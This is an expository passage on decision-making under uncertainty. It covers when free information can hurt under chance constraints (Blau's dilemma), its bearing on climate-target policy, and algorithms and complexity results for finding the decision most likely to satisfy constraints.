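An agent that doesn't trust its probabilities may be able to improve them before it decides. The dinner host could call the guests, and a government could wait for better climate science. The *value of information* is how much better the agent expects to do by learning something before deciding. With perfect information, the agent would learn how every uncertain event will turn out. *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* (1970) points out that no survey can be worth more than perfect information.

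Free information never hurts under the probability criterion or expected utility, but it can hurt under a chance constraint.

### Telephoning the guests

A host who knows nothing more about the guests serves red wine with turkey and succeeds with probability 0.5. A host who knew exactly who was coming would switch to white wine with fish if Pantagruel came without Gargantua. That case has probability 0.05, so the probability of success would rise to 0.55. Fargier and colleagues call a plan that assigns a decision to each world a *conditional decision*.

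Information cannot raise the probability of satisfying the constraints above 0.55, because with probability 0.45 Gargantua and Pantagruel both come, and no menu covers those worlds. In general, the maximum is the total probability of the worlds that at least one decision covers. A universal decision reaches this maximum without any information, so an agent that has one gains nothing by learning more.

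The host may have time for only one call. Suppose, as before, that a failed dinner is worth 0, a successful turkey dinner 10 and a successful beef dinner 30. Suppose also that a successful fish dinner is worth 10.

| The host learns whether | Best probability of success | Best expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0.50 | 6 |
| Grandgousier is coming | 0.50 | 9 |
| Gargantua is coming | 0.55 | 6.4 |
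| Pantagruel is coming | 0.55 | 6.5 |
| each of the three is coming | 0.55 | 9.5 |

The two criteria can disagree about what to find out as well as what to do. Under the probability criterion, calling Grandgousier is pointless, because turkey suits him whether or not he comes. Under that criterion, calling either of the others is as useful as calling all three. A host who maximises expected utility should call Grandgousier first, because beef has a much higher expected utility if he is staying at home.

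Neither host can lose by calling. Let d* be the best decision without information, let q(m) be the probability of receiving message m, and let p(d | m) be the probability of feasibility of d given that message. Then

$$\max_d\,p(d\mid m)\;\ge\;p(d^*\mid m)\quad\text{for every }m$$

$$\sum_m q(m)\,\max_d\,p(d\mid m)\;\ge\;\sum_m q(m)\,p(d^*\mid m)\;=\;p(d^*)$$

The first line holds because the agent can still choose d* after hearing the message. The second line averages over the messages. The same proof works with expected utility in place of p. Graves (1989) credits the expected-utility result to L. J. Savage and I. J. Good in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*.

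Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim about informed decisions. The proof assumes, among other things, that finding out doesn't change the facts. Suppose a call reminds Pantagruel about the dinner and raises the probability of his attending from 0.5 to 0.8. The host would then succeed with probability 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, and would have done better not to call.

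The agent also needs definite probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that Good's theorem doesn't carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs. Suppose one decision succeeds if a fair coin lands heads and another succeeds with probability 0.4. An agent who maximises the lowest probability of success chooses the coin. Then someone draws a ball from Ellsberg's urn, which holds red and black balls in unknown proportions, and tells the agent only whether coin and ball match (heads with red, or tails with black). The probability of heads now equals the proportion of red balls if they match and the proportion of black balls if they don't, and either proportion could be anything from 0 to 1. The lowest probability of heads is therefore 0 in both cases, so the agent switches to the decision that succeeds with probability 0.4.

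An agent who could commit in advance to ignoring the message would keep its 0.5. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proves that, under the cautious rule, free information can be bad only when the agent can't commit to ignoring it.

### When a chance constraint makes knowledge expensive

A firm has to build capacity at a cost of 1 per unit. Demand will be 1 unit with probability 0.9 and 10 units with probability 0.1. The firm wants the cheapest capacity that meets demand with probability at least 0.9.

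Suppose a firm faces demand of 1 with probability 0.9 and demand of 10 with probability 0.1. Without further information, it builds 1 unit, which costs 1 and is just reliable enough to satisfy the chance constraint. Now suppose the firm can learn the demand for free before it builds, and the constraint must still hold given what it learns. If demand is 1, it builds 1 unit. If demand is 10, it has to build 10, because any smaller capacity is certain to fall short. Its average cost is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9. The information has a value of −0.9, so the firm would pay up to 0.9 to avoid learning it.

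With a budget of 5, the uninformed firm still builds 1 unit and satisfies the constraint. But if the firm learns that demand is 10, no choice it can afford satisfies the constraint, so the problem has no solution.

The firm looks worse off because the calculation counts what it spends on capacity but not what it gains by meeting demand. Suppose each unit of unmet demand costs 5, and the firm minimises its total expected cost. Without information, it still builds 1 unit, because another unit costs 1 and saves only 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Its expected cost, including shortages, is 1 + 0.1 × 9 × 5 = 5.5. With information, it never runs short, and its expected cost falls to 1.9. The same information is now worth 3.6, because on average the firm spends 0.9 more on capacity but saves 4.5 on shortages.

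If the firm instead maximised the probability of meeting demand, the information would be worth nothing. With no budget limit, it could build 10 units and be certain to succeed. With a budget of 5, it would succeed with probability 0.9 whether it knew the demand or not.

Another solution is to apply the 0.9 requirement to the whole plan instead of to each message. The informed firm could then build 1 unit when demand is 1 and nothing when demand is 10, at an average cost of 0.9. Information is now worth 0.1, and it can never be harmful, since the firm can always keep its original plan. The drawback is that when demand is 10, the firm builds nothing, even if it could easily afford 10 units. Its justification is that it would have succeeded if demand had been 1, which is a poor reason to leave actual customers unserved.

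### Blau's dilemma

R. A. Blau's *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (1974) gives an example of harmful information. Perfect information and information from a sample both have negative value in the example, and perfect information has the lower value.

The firm's problem can produce the same pattern. Suppose a forecast warns of half the cases of high demand and never raises a false alarm. The firm builds 10 units after a warning, which has probability 0.05. Otherwise it builds 1 unit, because the probability of high demand without a warning is only about 0.053. Its average cost is 1.45, so the forecast is worth −0.45, compared with −0.9 for perfect information.

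Charnes and Cooper replied in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975). They separated the two parts of the dilemma, the negative values and their order, and complained that Blau had drawn broad conclusions about Bayesian and classical statistics without developing the connection. Their complaint leaves open whether information can have a negative value. Irving LaValle took up that question in *On information-augmented chance-constrained programs* (1986), which compares the best results the agent can attain under different assumptions about what it will learn.

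R. Jagannathan tried to treat information in the usual Bayesian way. *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models* (1985) considers an agent who knows the form of a probability distribution but not its parameters, and who can observe a sample before deciding. Jagannathan derived the value of the sample for problems in which the agent pays to correct failures, then obtained similar results for chance constraints by introducing a utility function.

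In *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”* (1987), LaValle objected that maximising this utility function is not equivalent to solving the original problem. Free information never lowers the maximum expected utility, but that doesn't refute Blau's example, which concerns the original problem.

Replacing a chance constraint with a penalty can leave the firm's decision unchanged before it learns anything but change it afterwards. Suppose the firm drops the constraint and pays a penalty K whenever it fails to meet demand. For any K between about 1.1 and 90, the uninformed firm builds 1 unit, just as it did under the constraint. With K = 50, a firm that learns demand is 10 builds 10 units, and the information is worth 4.1. With K = 5, it builds nothing because the penalty costs less than meeting demand, a choice the chance constraint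 forbids.

In *Response*, Jagannathan gave a counterexample to a narrower claim, that the utility function had to be linear in one of the probabilities, and said that LaValle had relied on a misstated result. Nau re-examined the equivalence question in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (1987) and used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming. Jagannathan may have been right about linearity, but that wouldn't make the two problems equivalent.

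Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, argues more generally that anyone who violates the independence axiom will avoid information in some situation. The probability criterion satisfies that axiom, but a fixed chance constraint violates it, as Arzac's investor did by changing funds when a coin flip was introduced.

### Limits on global warming

Blau's dilemma became relevant to climate policy when climate economists started using chance constraints. Governments have agreed to try to keep global warming below 2 °C, but nobody can guarantee this, because *climate sensitivity* (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) is uncertain. Economists therefore look for the cheapest policy that keeps warming below the limit with, say, a 66% probability. Scientists also expect to learn more about climate sensitivity while the policy is under way.

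Schmidt, Lorenz, Held and Kriegler examined learning under a limit on risk in a 2011 paper that is also a chapter of Lorenz (2011), *Uncertainty & Learning in Global Climate Analysis*. In their example, climate sensitivity is 2, 3 or 4 °C with equal probability, and society accepts at most a 50% risk of crossing a temperature limit. A lenient policy stays within the limit only if sensitivity is 2 °C, a moderate one also does so at 3 °C, and a strict one does so in every case. Without learning, society chooses the moderate policy, which has a 1/3 risk of crossing the limit. If it learns the true sensitivity first, it has to choose the least strict policy that stays within the limit.

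Suppose the three policies cost 1, 2 and 6. The uninformed society pays 2, while the informed one pays an average of 3, so the knowledge has a value of −1. If the strict policy is impossible, a society that learns the sensitivity is 4 °C can't meet its target. Perfect knowledge would create the same problem for any target that society can't meet for certain, because it turns every probability of meeting the target into 0 or 1.

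Schmidt and colleagues concluded that chance constraints are adequate when the agent will learn little, but unsuitable for climate policy. They proposed *cost-risk analysis*, which minimises

$$C+\beta R$$

where C is the cost of reducing emissions, R is the probability of exceeding the limit and β is the price that society puts on that risk. This is expected utility with a fixed penalty for failure, so free information can't hurt. Choosing β is difficult, as they admitted, but they thought it might be easier than putting a price on every kind of climate damage.

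Held (2020), in *Cost Risk Analysis*, reports a reviewer's view that one shouldn't ask about the value of information in a least-cost analysis, because the analysis leaves out the benefits. On this view, Blau's dilemma is no cause for worry. The diagnosis seems right, but it doesn't help a government decide how much to spend on climate research.

### Abandoning the limit

Neubersch, Held and Otto (2014), in *Operationalizing climate targets under learning*, were the first to put cost-risk analysis into a full model of the economy and the climate. They found that when society learned that the 2 °C limit would be very expensive to meet, the best policy was sometimes to stop reducing emissions altogether. Once warming is going to exceed 2 °C, R equals 1 whether warming reaches 2.1 °C or 5 °C, so further emissions cuts add to the cost without reducing the penalty.

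A small example shows how abrupt the change can be. Suppose warming would reach 4 °C without any effort, and holding it to T degrees costs (4 − T)². If the penalty for exceeding 2 °C is 6, holding warming to 2 °C is worthwhile because it costs only 4. Now suppose past emissions have made 2.1 °C the lowest possible warming. Holding warming to 2.1 °C would cost 9.61, made up of 3.61 for the effort and 6 for the penalty. Doing nothing would cost only the penalty, so it is cheaper to let warming reach 4 °C, even though the limit could be missed by only 0.1 °C.

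Neubersch and colleagues ruled this out with an axiom. If society finds that it has already exceeded the best total for emissions, the best total should rise by the excess and no more. To satisfy the axiom for every convex cost function (one in which each further reduction costs at least as much as the last), the penalty above the limit must also be convex, so it can't level off as the excess grows. The total of cost and penalty then has a single low point, and if that point is out of reach, the best remaining option is the nearest one. A fixed penalty creates two low points, one at the limit and one at no effort.

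They chose the simplest penalty that qualifies, one proportional to the excess. Society maximises

$$W=\sum_t\sum_s p_s\,\bigl\{U(t,s)-\beta\,\max(0,\;T(t,s)-T_g)\bigr\}\,e^{-\delta t}$$

Here p<sub>s</sub> is the probability of climate state s, U is the utility of consumption in year t, T is the warming, T<sub>g</sub> is the limit, and δ is the rate at which society discounts the future. Apart from discounting, a year half a degree above the limit counts half as much as a year one degree above it.

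Applied to the small example, with a penalty of 4 per degree, the new rule gives these results:

| Situation | Warming under a fixed penalty of 6 | Warming under a penalty of 4 per degree |
|---|---|---|
| 4 °C without effort | 2 °C | 2 °C |
| The same, but nothing below 2.1 °C is possible | 4 °C | 2.1 °C |
| 5 °C without effort, so that T costs (5 − T)² | 5 °C | 3 °C |

Neubersch and colleagues set β in the full model so that a society expecting to learn nothing would keep warming below 2 °C with a probability of 66%. This target was their interpretation of the wording of the 2011 United Nations climate conference. With this β, learning the true climate response in 2015 instead of 2075 was worth between 0.15% and 0.66% of consumption every year, depending on how society weighs risk and the future. The upper figure is about a third of the cost of reducing emissions.

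When the required probability of meeting the target is low, almost all the value of information comes from reducing the excess warming, but when it is high, most of the value comes from being able to emit more if the climate turns out to be less sensitive. A stricter target doesn't always make information more valuable. Lowering the warming limit from 2.25 °C to 2 °C did so only if the information arrived before 2020.

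The exact shape of the penalty had little effect on these figures. Making the penalty grow as a higher power of the excess, up to the fourth, changed the value of learning in 2015 by no more than 6%. But Held warns that a steeper penalty can cause the opposite problem from giving up. If very high climate sensitivities are likely enough, the expected benefit of cutting emissions a little further can become infinite, and society should then make the greatest possible effort whatever the cost. Held suggests either stopping the penalty from getting steeper beyond some temperature or keeping the proportional version.

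### Planning as if nothing will be learned

Despite these problems, chance constraints remain in use. *Negative emissions to mitigate Earth system risks* (Gasser, Rezai and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of planning with a model that represents uncertainty about the climate as 600 equally likely states. The usual approach finds the best path for each state separately, as if the planner already knew which one was real. The paper's approach finds a single path for all 600 states and requires that path to stay within the limit in a chosen fraction of them.

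For a 2 °C limit and a 50% probability of success, the single path reaches net-zero emissions only three years earlier than the median of the separate paths, and its carbon price in 2030 is 8% higher. For 1.5 °C, net zero comes 35 years earlier and the price is 64% higher. Keeping warming below 1.5 °C with 95% probability was impossible under the assumptions about technology.

On the single path, carbon dioxide removal also continues after the limit is reached, as a precaution in case warming peaks late. Gasser and colleagues treat the extra carbon price as indicating how much better knowledge would be worth. The extra was 138% for a limit on permafrost thaw, which scientists understand poorly, and 4% for a limit on ocean acidification, which they understand well, although the required probabilities also differed.

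Gasser and colleagues avoid Blau's dilemma by assuming that society learns nothing more about the climate. They defend this assumption by arguing that decades of research have hardly narrowed the range for climate sensitivity, and that any schedule of future discoveries would be arbitrary. They also argue that learning would have to be very fast to change what governments should do in the next few years.

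But Gasser and colleagues also expect governments to revise their plans as knowledge improves. If a government keeps the same limit and required probability, the dilemma returns. For example, a discovery could leave no policy with even a 50% chance of staying below 1.5 °C. The chance constraint would then rule out every policy, while the probability criterion would still select the policy most likely to stay below the limit, provided that at least one had some chance of doing so.

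### When success is out of reach

If no chance remains of satisfying the constraints, the probability criterion ranks every decision equally. This differs slightly from what Neubersch and colleagues found. In their model, emissions reductions stopped because stopping saved money, whereas an agent who cares only about p(d) has no reason either to stop or to continue. That indifference is also worrying, because it extends to decisions with very different results. If the dinner host learns that all three guests are coming, red wine with turkey will disappoint only Pantagruel and white wine with beef will disappoint everyone, yet the criterion ranks the two equally.

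Under this criterion, how badly a decision fails never affects the choice, whether or not the agent learns first. Learning exposes this, which is easier to overlook while the decision might still succeed.

The agent could break ties by choosing the option that misses the constraints by the least. This helps when no option can satisfy the constraints, but not when one has a tiny chance of doing so. In the last row of the table, warming would reach 5 °C without effort. Suppose society can spend at most 4. It can hold warming to 3 °C for certain, or spend the money on an untested technology that has a 0.01 chance of holding it to 2 °C and otherwise does nothing. With a limit of 2 °C, the two options aren't tied, and the probability criterion selects the technology because a 0.01 chance of success is better than none. Society then accepts a 99% chance of 5 °C.

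A better repair is to ask whether the limit is known. Suppose the most warming that society can safely tolerate is equally likely to be anywhere between 2 °C and 6 °C. Holding warming to 3 °C then succeeds with probability 0.75, while the technology succeeds with probability 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.25 ≈ 0.26. The criterion now favours limiting warming even after 2 °C is out of reach, rather than gambling everything on getting back to it. For warming in this range, a penalty of 4 per degree above 2 °C equals a fixed penalty of 16 multiplied by the probability of exceeding the uncertain limit. Neubersch and colleagues' remedy can therefore be read as the probability criterion's usual translation into expected utility, with an uncertain limit.

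So the objection is decisive against using a sharp 2 °C limit in this way, since few people think 2.1 °C would be as bad as 5 °C. The objection doesn't apply when all failures are equally bad. For example, a traveller who needs both a visa and a passport should stop queuing for the passport once she learns that the embassy has refused her visa.

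## How the most feasible decision is computed

An agent can apply the probability criterion without knowing any utilities. For some problems, this calculation is also easier than maximising expected utility. For many others it is harder, because finding the probability that many requirements all hold takes more work than averaging a sum of separate benefits.

The dinner host has six menus and eight worlds, so checking every combination takes 48 steps. A contractor with 30 yes-or-no choices and 30 uncertain events has about a billion decisions and a billion worlds, or more than 10<sup>18</sup> combinations. A program for problems of that size has to avoid checking most of the combinations.

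### Rejecting many menus at once

The algorithm that Fargier and colleagues published in 1995 uses *branch and bound*. It builds a decision one choice at a time. After each choice, it removes every parameter value that would now break a constraint and calculates the total probability of the worlds that remain. If this total is no higher than p(d) for the best complete decision found so far, it abandons the partial decision and tries another.

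For the dinner, the search takes four steps if the program chooses the wine first and tries red before white:

| Choices so far | Who must stay away | Probability of the remaining worlds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Nobody | 1 | Carry on, without fish |
| Red, turkey | Pantagruel | 0.5 | Best menu so far |
| Red, beef | Grandgousier, Pantagruel | 0.2 | Reject |
| White | Gargantua | 0.1 | Reject, whatever the main course |

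The last step eliminates three menus at once. This is safe because further choices can only rule out more worlds. White wine works only if Gargantua stays away, so no menu with white wine can succeed with a probability above 0.1, and the program has already found another menu that succeeds with probability 0.5.

If the parameters are independent, the total is quick to calculate. For each parameter, the program adds up the probabilities of the remaining values, then multiplies these sums together. For red wine with beef, this gives 0.4 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.2.

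For a complete menu, the total equals p(d), but only because each of the dinner's constraints involves at most one guest. Suppose the turkey could feed only one person. Grandgousier and Gargantua couldn't both come, but either could come alone, so the program couldn't cross either of them off. The total for red wine with turkey would stay at 0.5, while p(d) would be 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.23. The total would still be an upper limit on p(d), but the program would need another way to find p(d) itself.

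The order of the choices affects how much work the search saves. If the program tried white wine first, it would take seven steps, because it would have no good menu to compare the white-wine menus with. The program can also stop early and return the best decision it has found so far. In the search above, it has already found the turkey after two steps.

Fargier and colleagues expected that including utilities would not make the computation much harder. With the earlier utilities for the dinner, turkey has an expected utility of 5 and beef 6. If no successful dinner is worth more than 30, no menu with white wine can exceed 0.1 × 30 = 3. The program chooses beef, taking the same four steps as it did without utilities.

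### Guessing and counting

In the worst case, branch and bound rules out almost no decisions early, and the search takes as long as checking every one. Computer scientists classify problems by how the work grows in the worst case. A problem is in *NP* if a proposed solution can be checked quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Ordinary constraint satisfaction is *NP-complete*, which means it is in NP and at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Nobody has found a quick method for solving NP-complete problems.

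When the outcome depends on unknown facts, even checking a proposed decision can be slow, because p(d) is a sum over all the worlds. The standard example is MAJSAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula is true for most assignments of true or false to its variables. MAJSAT is complete for the complexity class PP, which covers counting problems of this kind.

An agent that wants the most feasible decision has to search through the possible decisions as well as count the outcomes that satisfy the constraints. *E-MAJSAT* combines the two tasks. The agent sets some of the formula's variables and chance sets the rest, and the problem is to decide whether the agent can set its variables so that the formula is true for most settings of the others. If the agent sets all the variables, this is an ordinary NP-complete problem, and if chance sets them all, it is MAJSAT. *The Computational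 Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* proves that E-MAJSAT is complete for NP<sup>PP</sup>. Any problem in this class can be solved by guessing an answer and then checking it with a *counting oracle*, an imaginary device that solves any PP problem in a single step. *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* (2013) places a related problem in the same class, which is to decide whether a good fixed sequence of actions exists when the situation is described compactly.

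The dinner problem is easier than this because the host can evaluate a menu by multiplying three numbers. Deciding whether any menu reaches a given probability is then just an NP problem, however many guests there are. Counting becomes difficult when a constraint depends on several parameters at once, as when a building project might be late only if two of its five suppliers fail in the same month.

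Fargier and colleagues found a similar pattern in 1996 for problems that list the possible worlds without giving their probabilities. They call a problem *consistent* if every possible world has some decision that covers it, so that an agent who learned the facts first could always succeed. Deciding whether a problem is consistent is complete for the complexity class Π<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>, which is probably harder than NP. Showing that a problem is not consistent requires finding a world and proving that no decision works in it.

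Deciding whether a single decision works in every world is in a companion class, Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>. But if each constraint links only two variables, and the parameters can take their values in any combination, this problem is only NP-complete. For example, a host with 30 guests could check a menu against each guest separately instead of checking a billion combinations of guests.

Problems are harder still when decisions and discoveries alternate. Toby Walsh gives an example in *Stochastic Constraint Programming*. Each quarter, a publisher must decide how many copies of a book to print before learning demand, which is equally likely to be any whole number from 100 to 105. Unsold copies carry over. The publisher wants to meet demand in every quarter with probability at least 0.8. One policy for two quarters is to print 104 copies in the first. If first-quarter demand was 100, the publisher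 prints 100 more in the second, and otherwise prints one copy more than first-quarter demand. This policy meets demand in both quarters in 29 of the 36 equally likely cases, a probability of about 0.81.

With any number of stages, the problem is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes (the class *PSPACE*). Walsh's faster search took 19 seconds for four quarters and 510 seconds for five, on a computer that was already old. At that rate, adding a quarter multiplies the search time by about 27, so a computer a thousand times faster could solve problems only about two quarters longer in the same time.

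As a shortcut, Walsh also suggests replacing each unknown with its most probable value and solving the resulting ordinary problem. This can fail in the dinner example, where the two most probable worlds are equally likely, at 0.27 each. If the host assumes that everyone but Pantagruel will come, the answer is turkey, but if the host assumes that all three guests will come, there is no solution. A later version of *Stochastic Constraint Programming*, by Tarim, Manandhar and Walsh, keeps the different scenarios but translates them into one large conventional constraint problem that existing programs can solve.

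*An ASP-based approach to Solving General Stochastic Two-Player Games* (2026) draws on a version of these problems with an opponent, in which the agent sets some variables, the opponent sets others and the rest are random. The value of a formula is the highest probability with which the agent can make it true.

In the worst case, maximising expected utility is no easier than maximising p(d). The probability criterion is expected utility with a step utility, so any method that could always maximise expected utility quickly could also maximise p(d) quickly. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) proves that computing an exact *Bayes action*, the choice with the highest expected utility given the evidence, is PP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PP. Maximising p(d) is also not much harder than maximising expected utility in the worst case, because the earlier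 translation of expected utility into a probability adds only one parameter and one constraint.

### Sums are easier than conjunctions

Many real problems are not worst cases, because their utility is a sum of separate parts. Pralet, Verfaillie and Schiex (2007), in *An Algebraic Graphical Model for Decision with Uncertainties, Feasibilities, and Utilities*, write the two kinds of problem in a common form. Let C<sub>i</sub>(d, w) be 1 if decision d meets constraint i in world w and 0 if it doesn't, and let U<sub>i</sub>(d, w) be the i-th part of the utility. For an agent that decides only once, the two criteria become

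$$p(d)=\sum_w P(w)\prod_i C_i(d,w)\qquad\qquad EU(d)=\sum_w P(w)\sum_i U_i(d,w)$$

The only difference is that one multiplies where the other adds. But the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the agent can calculate the expected value of each part on its own:

$$EU(d)=\sum_i\Big(\sum_w P(w)\,U_i(d,w)\Big)$$

Suppose a specification has 40 clauses, each depending on only three of 60 events that may or may not happen. If the client pays separately for each clause, the contractor can work out the average payment for a plan by considering eight cases per clause, or 320 in all. If the client pays only when the work meets all 40 clauses, the contractor needs p(d), and the clauses may overlap in a way that leaves no shortcut to summing over more than 10<sup>18</sup> worlds.

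p(d) depends on how the clauses are related, so it can't be computed by treating them one at a time. Suppose three clauses each hold with probability 0.9. On average 2.7 of them hold, however they are related. The probability that all three hold is 0.9 if they always fail together, 0.729 if they are independent, and 0.7 if no two ever fail at once.

Specialised programs can often be much faster than listing the worlds. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) describes *weighted model counting*, the general form of the calculation that the contractor needs. Adding up benefits also makes each plan easier to evaluate, though not necessarily the best plan easier to find, since there may still be a billion plans. Even so, an agent whose benefits really do add up has a computational reason, as well as the usual ones, not to turn them into requirements.

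### Choosing from a continuous range

An investor who can split money in any proportion has infinitely many decisions. If the result is normally distributed and has to reach a single threshold t, the most feasible decision is the one with the highest (μ − t)/σ. Take the earlier investments A and B with a threshold of 3, and suppose that they are independent and the investor can put a share x in B and the rest in A. The ratio is then

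$$\frac{3+4x}{\sqrt{4(1-x)^2+64x^2}}$$

A program can maximise this by *bisection*. It picks a number k and looks for a mixture whose floor, the mean minus k standard deviations, is at least 3. If such a mixture exists, the best ratio is at least k and the program tries a higher k. Otherwise, it tries a lower k. If the program starts with a range from 1 to 2, it finds a mixture at 1.5, none at 1.75 and one at 1.625. Each step halves the range, so ten steps find the ratio to within 0.001. The best mixture has about 13% in B and a ratio of 1.74. It succeeds with probability 0.959, compared with 0.933 for A alone and 0.809 for B alone.

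When k is positive, each of these searches is easy because the floor has a single peak. A program that keeps moving towards better mixtures can't get stuck on one that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. If even the best decision has less than a 0.5 chance of success, k is negative and a wider spread raises the floor. There may then be several peaks, so the program may get stuck.

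Ishii, Nishida and Nanbu (1978), in *A Generalized Chance Constraint Programming Problem*, also halve intervals to find the solution, but their agent chooses both the target and the probability of meeting it, weighing the two against each other. (They use "P model" for a problem with a fixed probability and a variable target, the reverse of Charnes and Cooper's usage.) An investor who maximises the average result can skip this search and put 100% in B, which has the higher mean.

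With several requirements there is usually no such ratio, but the problem may still have a single peak. The best-known condition comes from the mathematician András Prékopa. A probability density f is *log-concave* if, for any two points u and v and any λ between 0 and 1,

$$f(\lambda u+(1-\lambda)v)\;\ge\;f(u)^{\lambda}\,f(v)^{1-\lambda}$$

*Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (Nemirovski and Shapiro, 2006) states the following result. Suppose the unknown quantities have a log-concave distribution, and whenever two pairs of a decision and a world satisfy the constraints, any weighted average of the pairs does too. Then if two decisions each satisfy the constraints with probability at least 0.9, so does any weighted average of them, and the same is true for any other probability level. Normal and exponential densities are log-concave, while a density with two separate peaks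 is not.

Suppose a firm has to divide 120 units of stock between two towns, whose demands are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If it sends x units to one town, with x between 20 and 100, it meets both demands with probability x(120 − x)/10,000. This probability has a single peak of 0.36, when each town gets 60 units.

*Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* found that taking logarithms makes the probability constraint concave in an important class of problems like this one. Since the two towns' demands are independent, the probability of meeting both is the product of the probabilities of meeting each, and its logarithm is a sum. The firm can therefore score each town separately and add the scores, as it could with an additive utility. The paper also found that the constraint isn't concave when the uncertain quantities multiply the decisions, as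 when a farmer chooses how much land to plant without knowing the yield per hectare.

When Prékopa's condition doesn't hold, good decisions can be far apart, with much worse ones between them. Suppose exactly one of two towns will need 10 units, with equal probability, and the firm has only 10. Sending them all to either town succeeds with probability 0.5, but sending 5 to each is certain to fail. A program that starts with the even split and tries small changes will find no improvement, because p(d) is 0 for all of them.

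A firm that minimised the average shortage would not have this problem, because the average is 5 units at either extreme and at the even split. The shortage in each world is a convex function of the decision, and an average of convex functions is convex whatever the probabilities are. Likewise, expected utility is concave if the utility in every world is concave. A step utility isn't concave, so the probability criterion has a single peak only when the distribution happens to smooth out the steps.

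### Safe answers to difficult problems

When p(d) has no convenient shape, Nemirovski and Shapiro replace the step with a convex function that never lies below it. Let F be the amount by which the result misses the requirement, so that F is negative when the agent has something to spare. For any positive number t,

$$P(F>0)\;\le\;E\big[\max(0,\;1+F/t)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the average of a quantity that is more than 1 for every failure and at least 0 for every success, so it can't be lower than the probability of failure. Any decision that keeps this average below 0.05 therefore fails with probability below 0.05, and finding one is a convex problem if F is convex in the decision. Nemirovski and Shapiro show that no other function used in this way gives a tighter limit. They also propose a looser version with an exponential function, the *Bernstein approximation*, which is easier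 to compute when many independent unknowns add up.

The answers are safe but can be very cautious. The repair contract described earlier has a 0.05 probability of failing, and when it fails it misses the $100,000 threshold by the full $100,000. The best t for the contract is $10,000, which gives a limit of 0.05 × (1 + 10) = 0.55. The new shop fails twice as often but misses by only $10,000, and its limit is 0.13. A firm that minimised the limit would choose the shop, although the contract is more likely to succeed. These limits equal β in the satisficing measure based on conditional value-at-risk, so the firm would in effect have switched to that measure.

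Deo and Murthy (2025), in *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization*, worked out how much this caution adds to the cost when an agent needs very high reliability, such as an electricity company that must almost never cut off its customers. If extreme events are rare enough, as with normal distributions, the extra cost is negligible relative to the total. If the distribution has heavy tails, the safe answer costs more by a constant factor, and a simple search along a line can remove most of the excess. Some other popular methods do much worse. For example, guarding against every distribution with a given mean and variance can make the cost exponentially higher.

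Another approach is to minimise a convex function instead of maximising p(d) directly. *Probability Maximization via Minkowski Functionals* (2018) proves that 1/p(d) is convex for one class of problems with symmetric log-concave uncertainty. Minimising it gives exactly the decision with the highest p(d), with no safety margin. Cordiano, Jafarian and De Schutter (2025), in *Uncertainty Partitioning with Probabilistic Feasibility and Performance Guarantees for Chance-Constrained Optimization*, divide the possible worlds into regions, and the user chooses how many. More regions make the answer less cautious but take longer to compute.

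### Estimating the probability from samples

Sometimes the only practical way to evaluate a decision is to simulate it. A program draws N worlds at random, and the share of them that a decision covers is an estimate of p(d). To find the decision that covers the most samples, the program can give each sample w<sub>i</sub> a yes-or-no variable z<sub>i</sub> and solve

$$\max_{d,\,z}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}z_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad F(d,w_i)\le M(1-z_i),\quad z_i\in\{0,1\}$$

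where M is larger than any possible miss. Setting z<sub>i</sub> to 1 forces the decision to succeed in sample i, and setting it to 0 gives up on that sample. With a thousand samples there are 2<sup>1000</sup> ways to choose which ones to give up on, though good programs avoid trying most of them. Maximising the average of a concave utility over the same samples needs no yes-or-no variables.

*Hoeffding's inequality* gives a sufficient number of samples. For a single decision, the estimate is wrong by ε or more with probability at most 2e<sup>−2Nε²</sup>. To compare m decisions, the agent can add up these probabilities. All m estimates are then within ε of the truth with probability at least 95% if

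$$N\;\ge\;\frac{\ln(2m/0.05)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

| Number of decisions | Largest error | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.05 | 1,097 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 3,501 |
| 6 | 0.005 | 109,613 |

Comparing many more decisions requires few extra samples, but making the estimates ten times as accurate requires a hundred times as many. If each estimated probability of satisfying the constraints is within 0.05 of the true value, the decision with the highest estimate has a true probability at most 0.1 below that of the best decision.

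The probability criterion can need fewer samples. Turkey's probability of success is at least 0.3 higher than any other menu's, so estimates within 0.15 are enough to identify it, and 122 samples suffice. A host who maximises expected utility needs nearly 9,900 samples by the same inequality, because beef leads turkey by only 1 on a scale from 0 to 30. A rare outcome with an enormous utility can also dominate the average yet be missing from the sample, whereas a success never counts for more than 1.

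Rare failures cause the opposite problem. A decision that fails once in 2,000 worlds has a 0.61 chance of passing 1,000 random tests without a failure, so it will often appear never to fail. Deo and Murthy note that, without further assumptions, N samples can't identify a decision whose probability of failure is below 1/N. In their transport example with 1,000 samples, the usual method never found a decision that failed less than once in 1,000, however high they set the target. They instead solve the problem at levels of reliability that the data can support, then extrapolate using a mild assumption about the distribution. They show that this comes close to the lowest possible probability of failure for a given budget.

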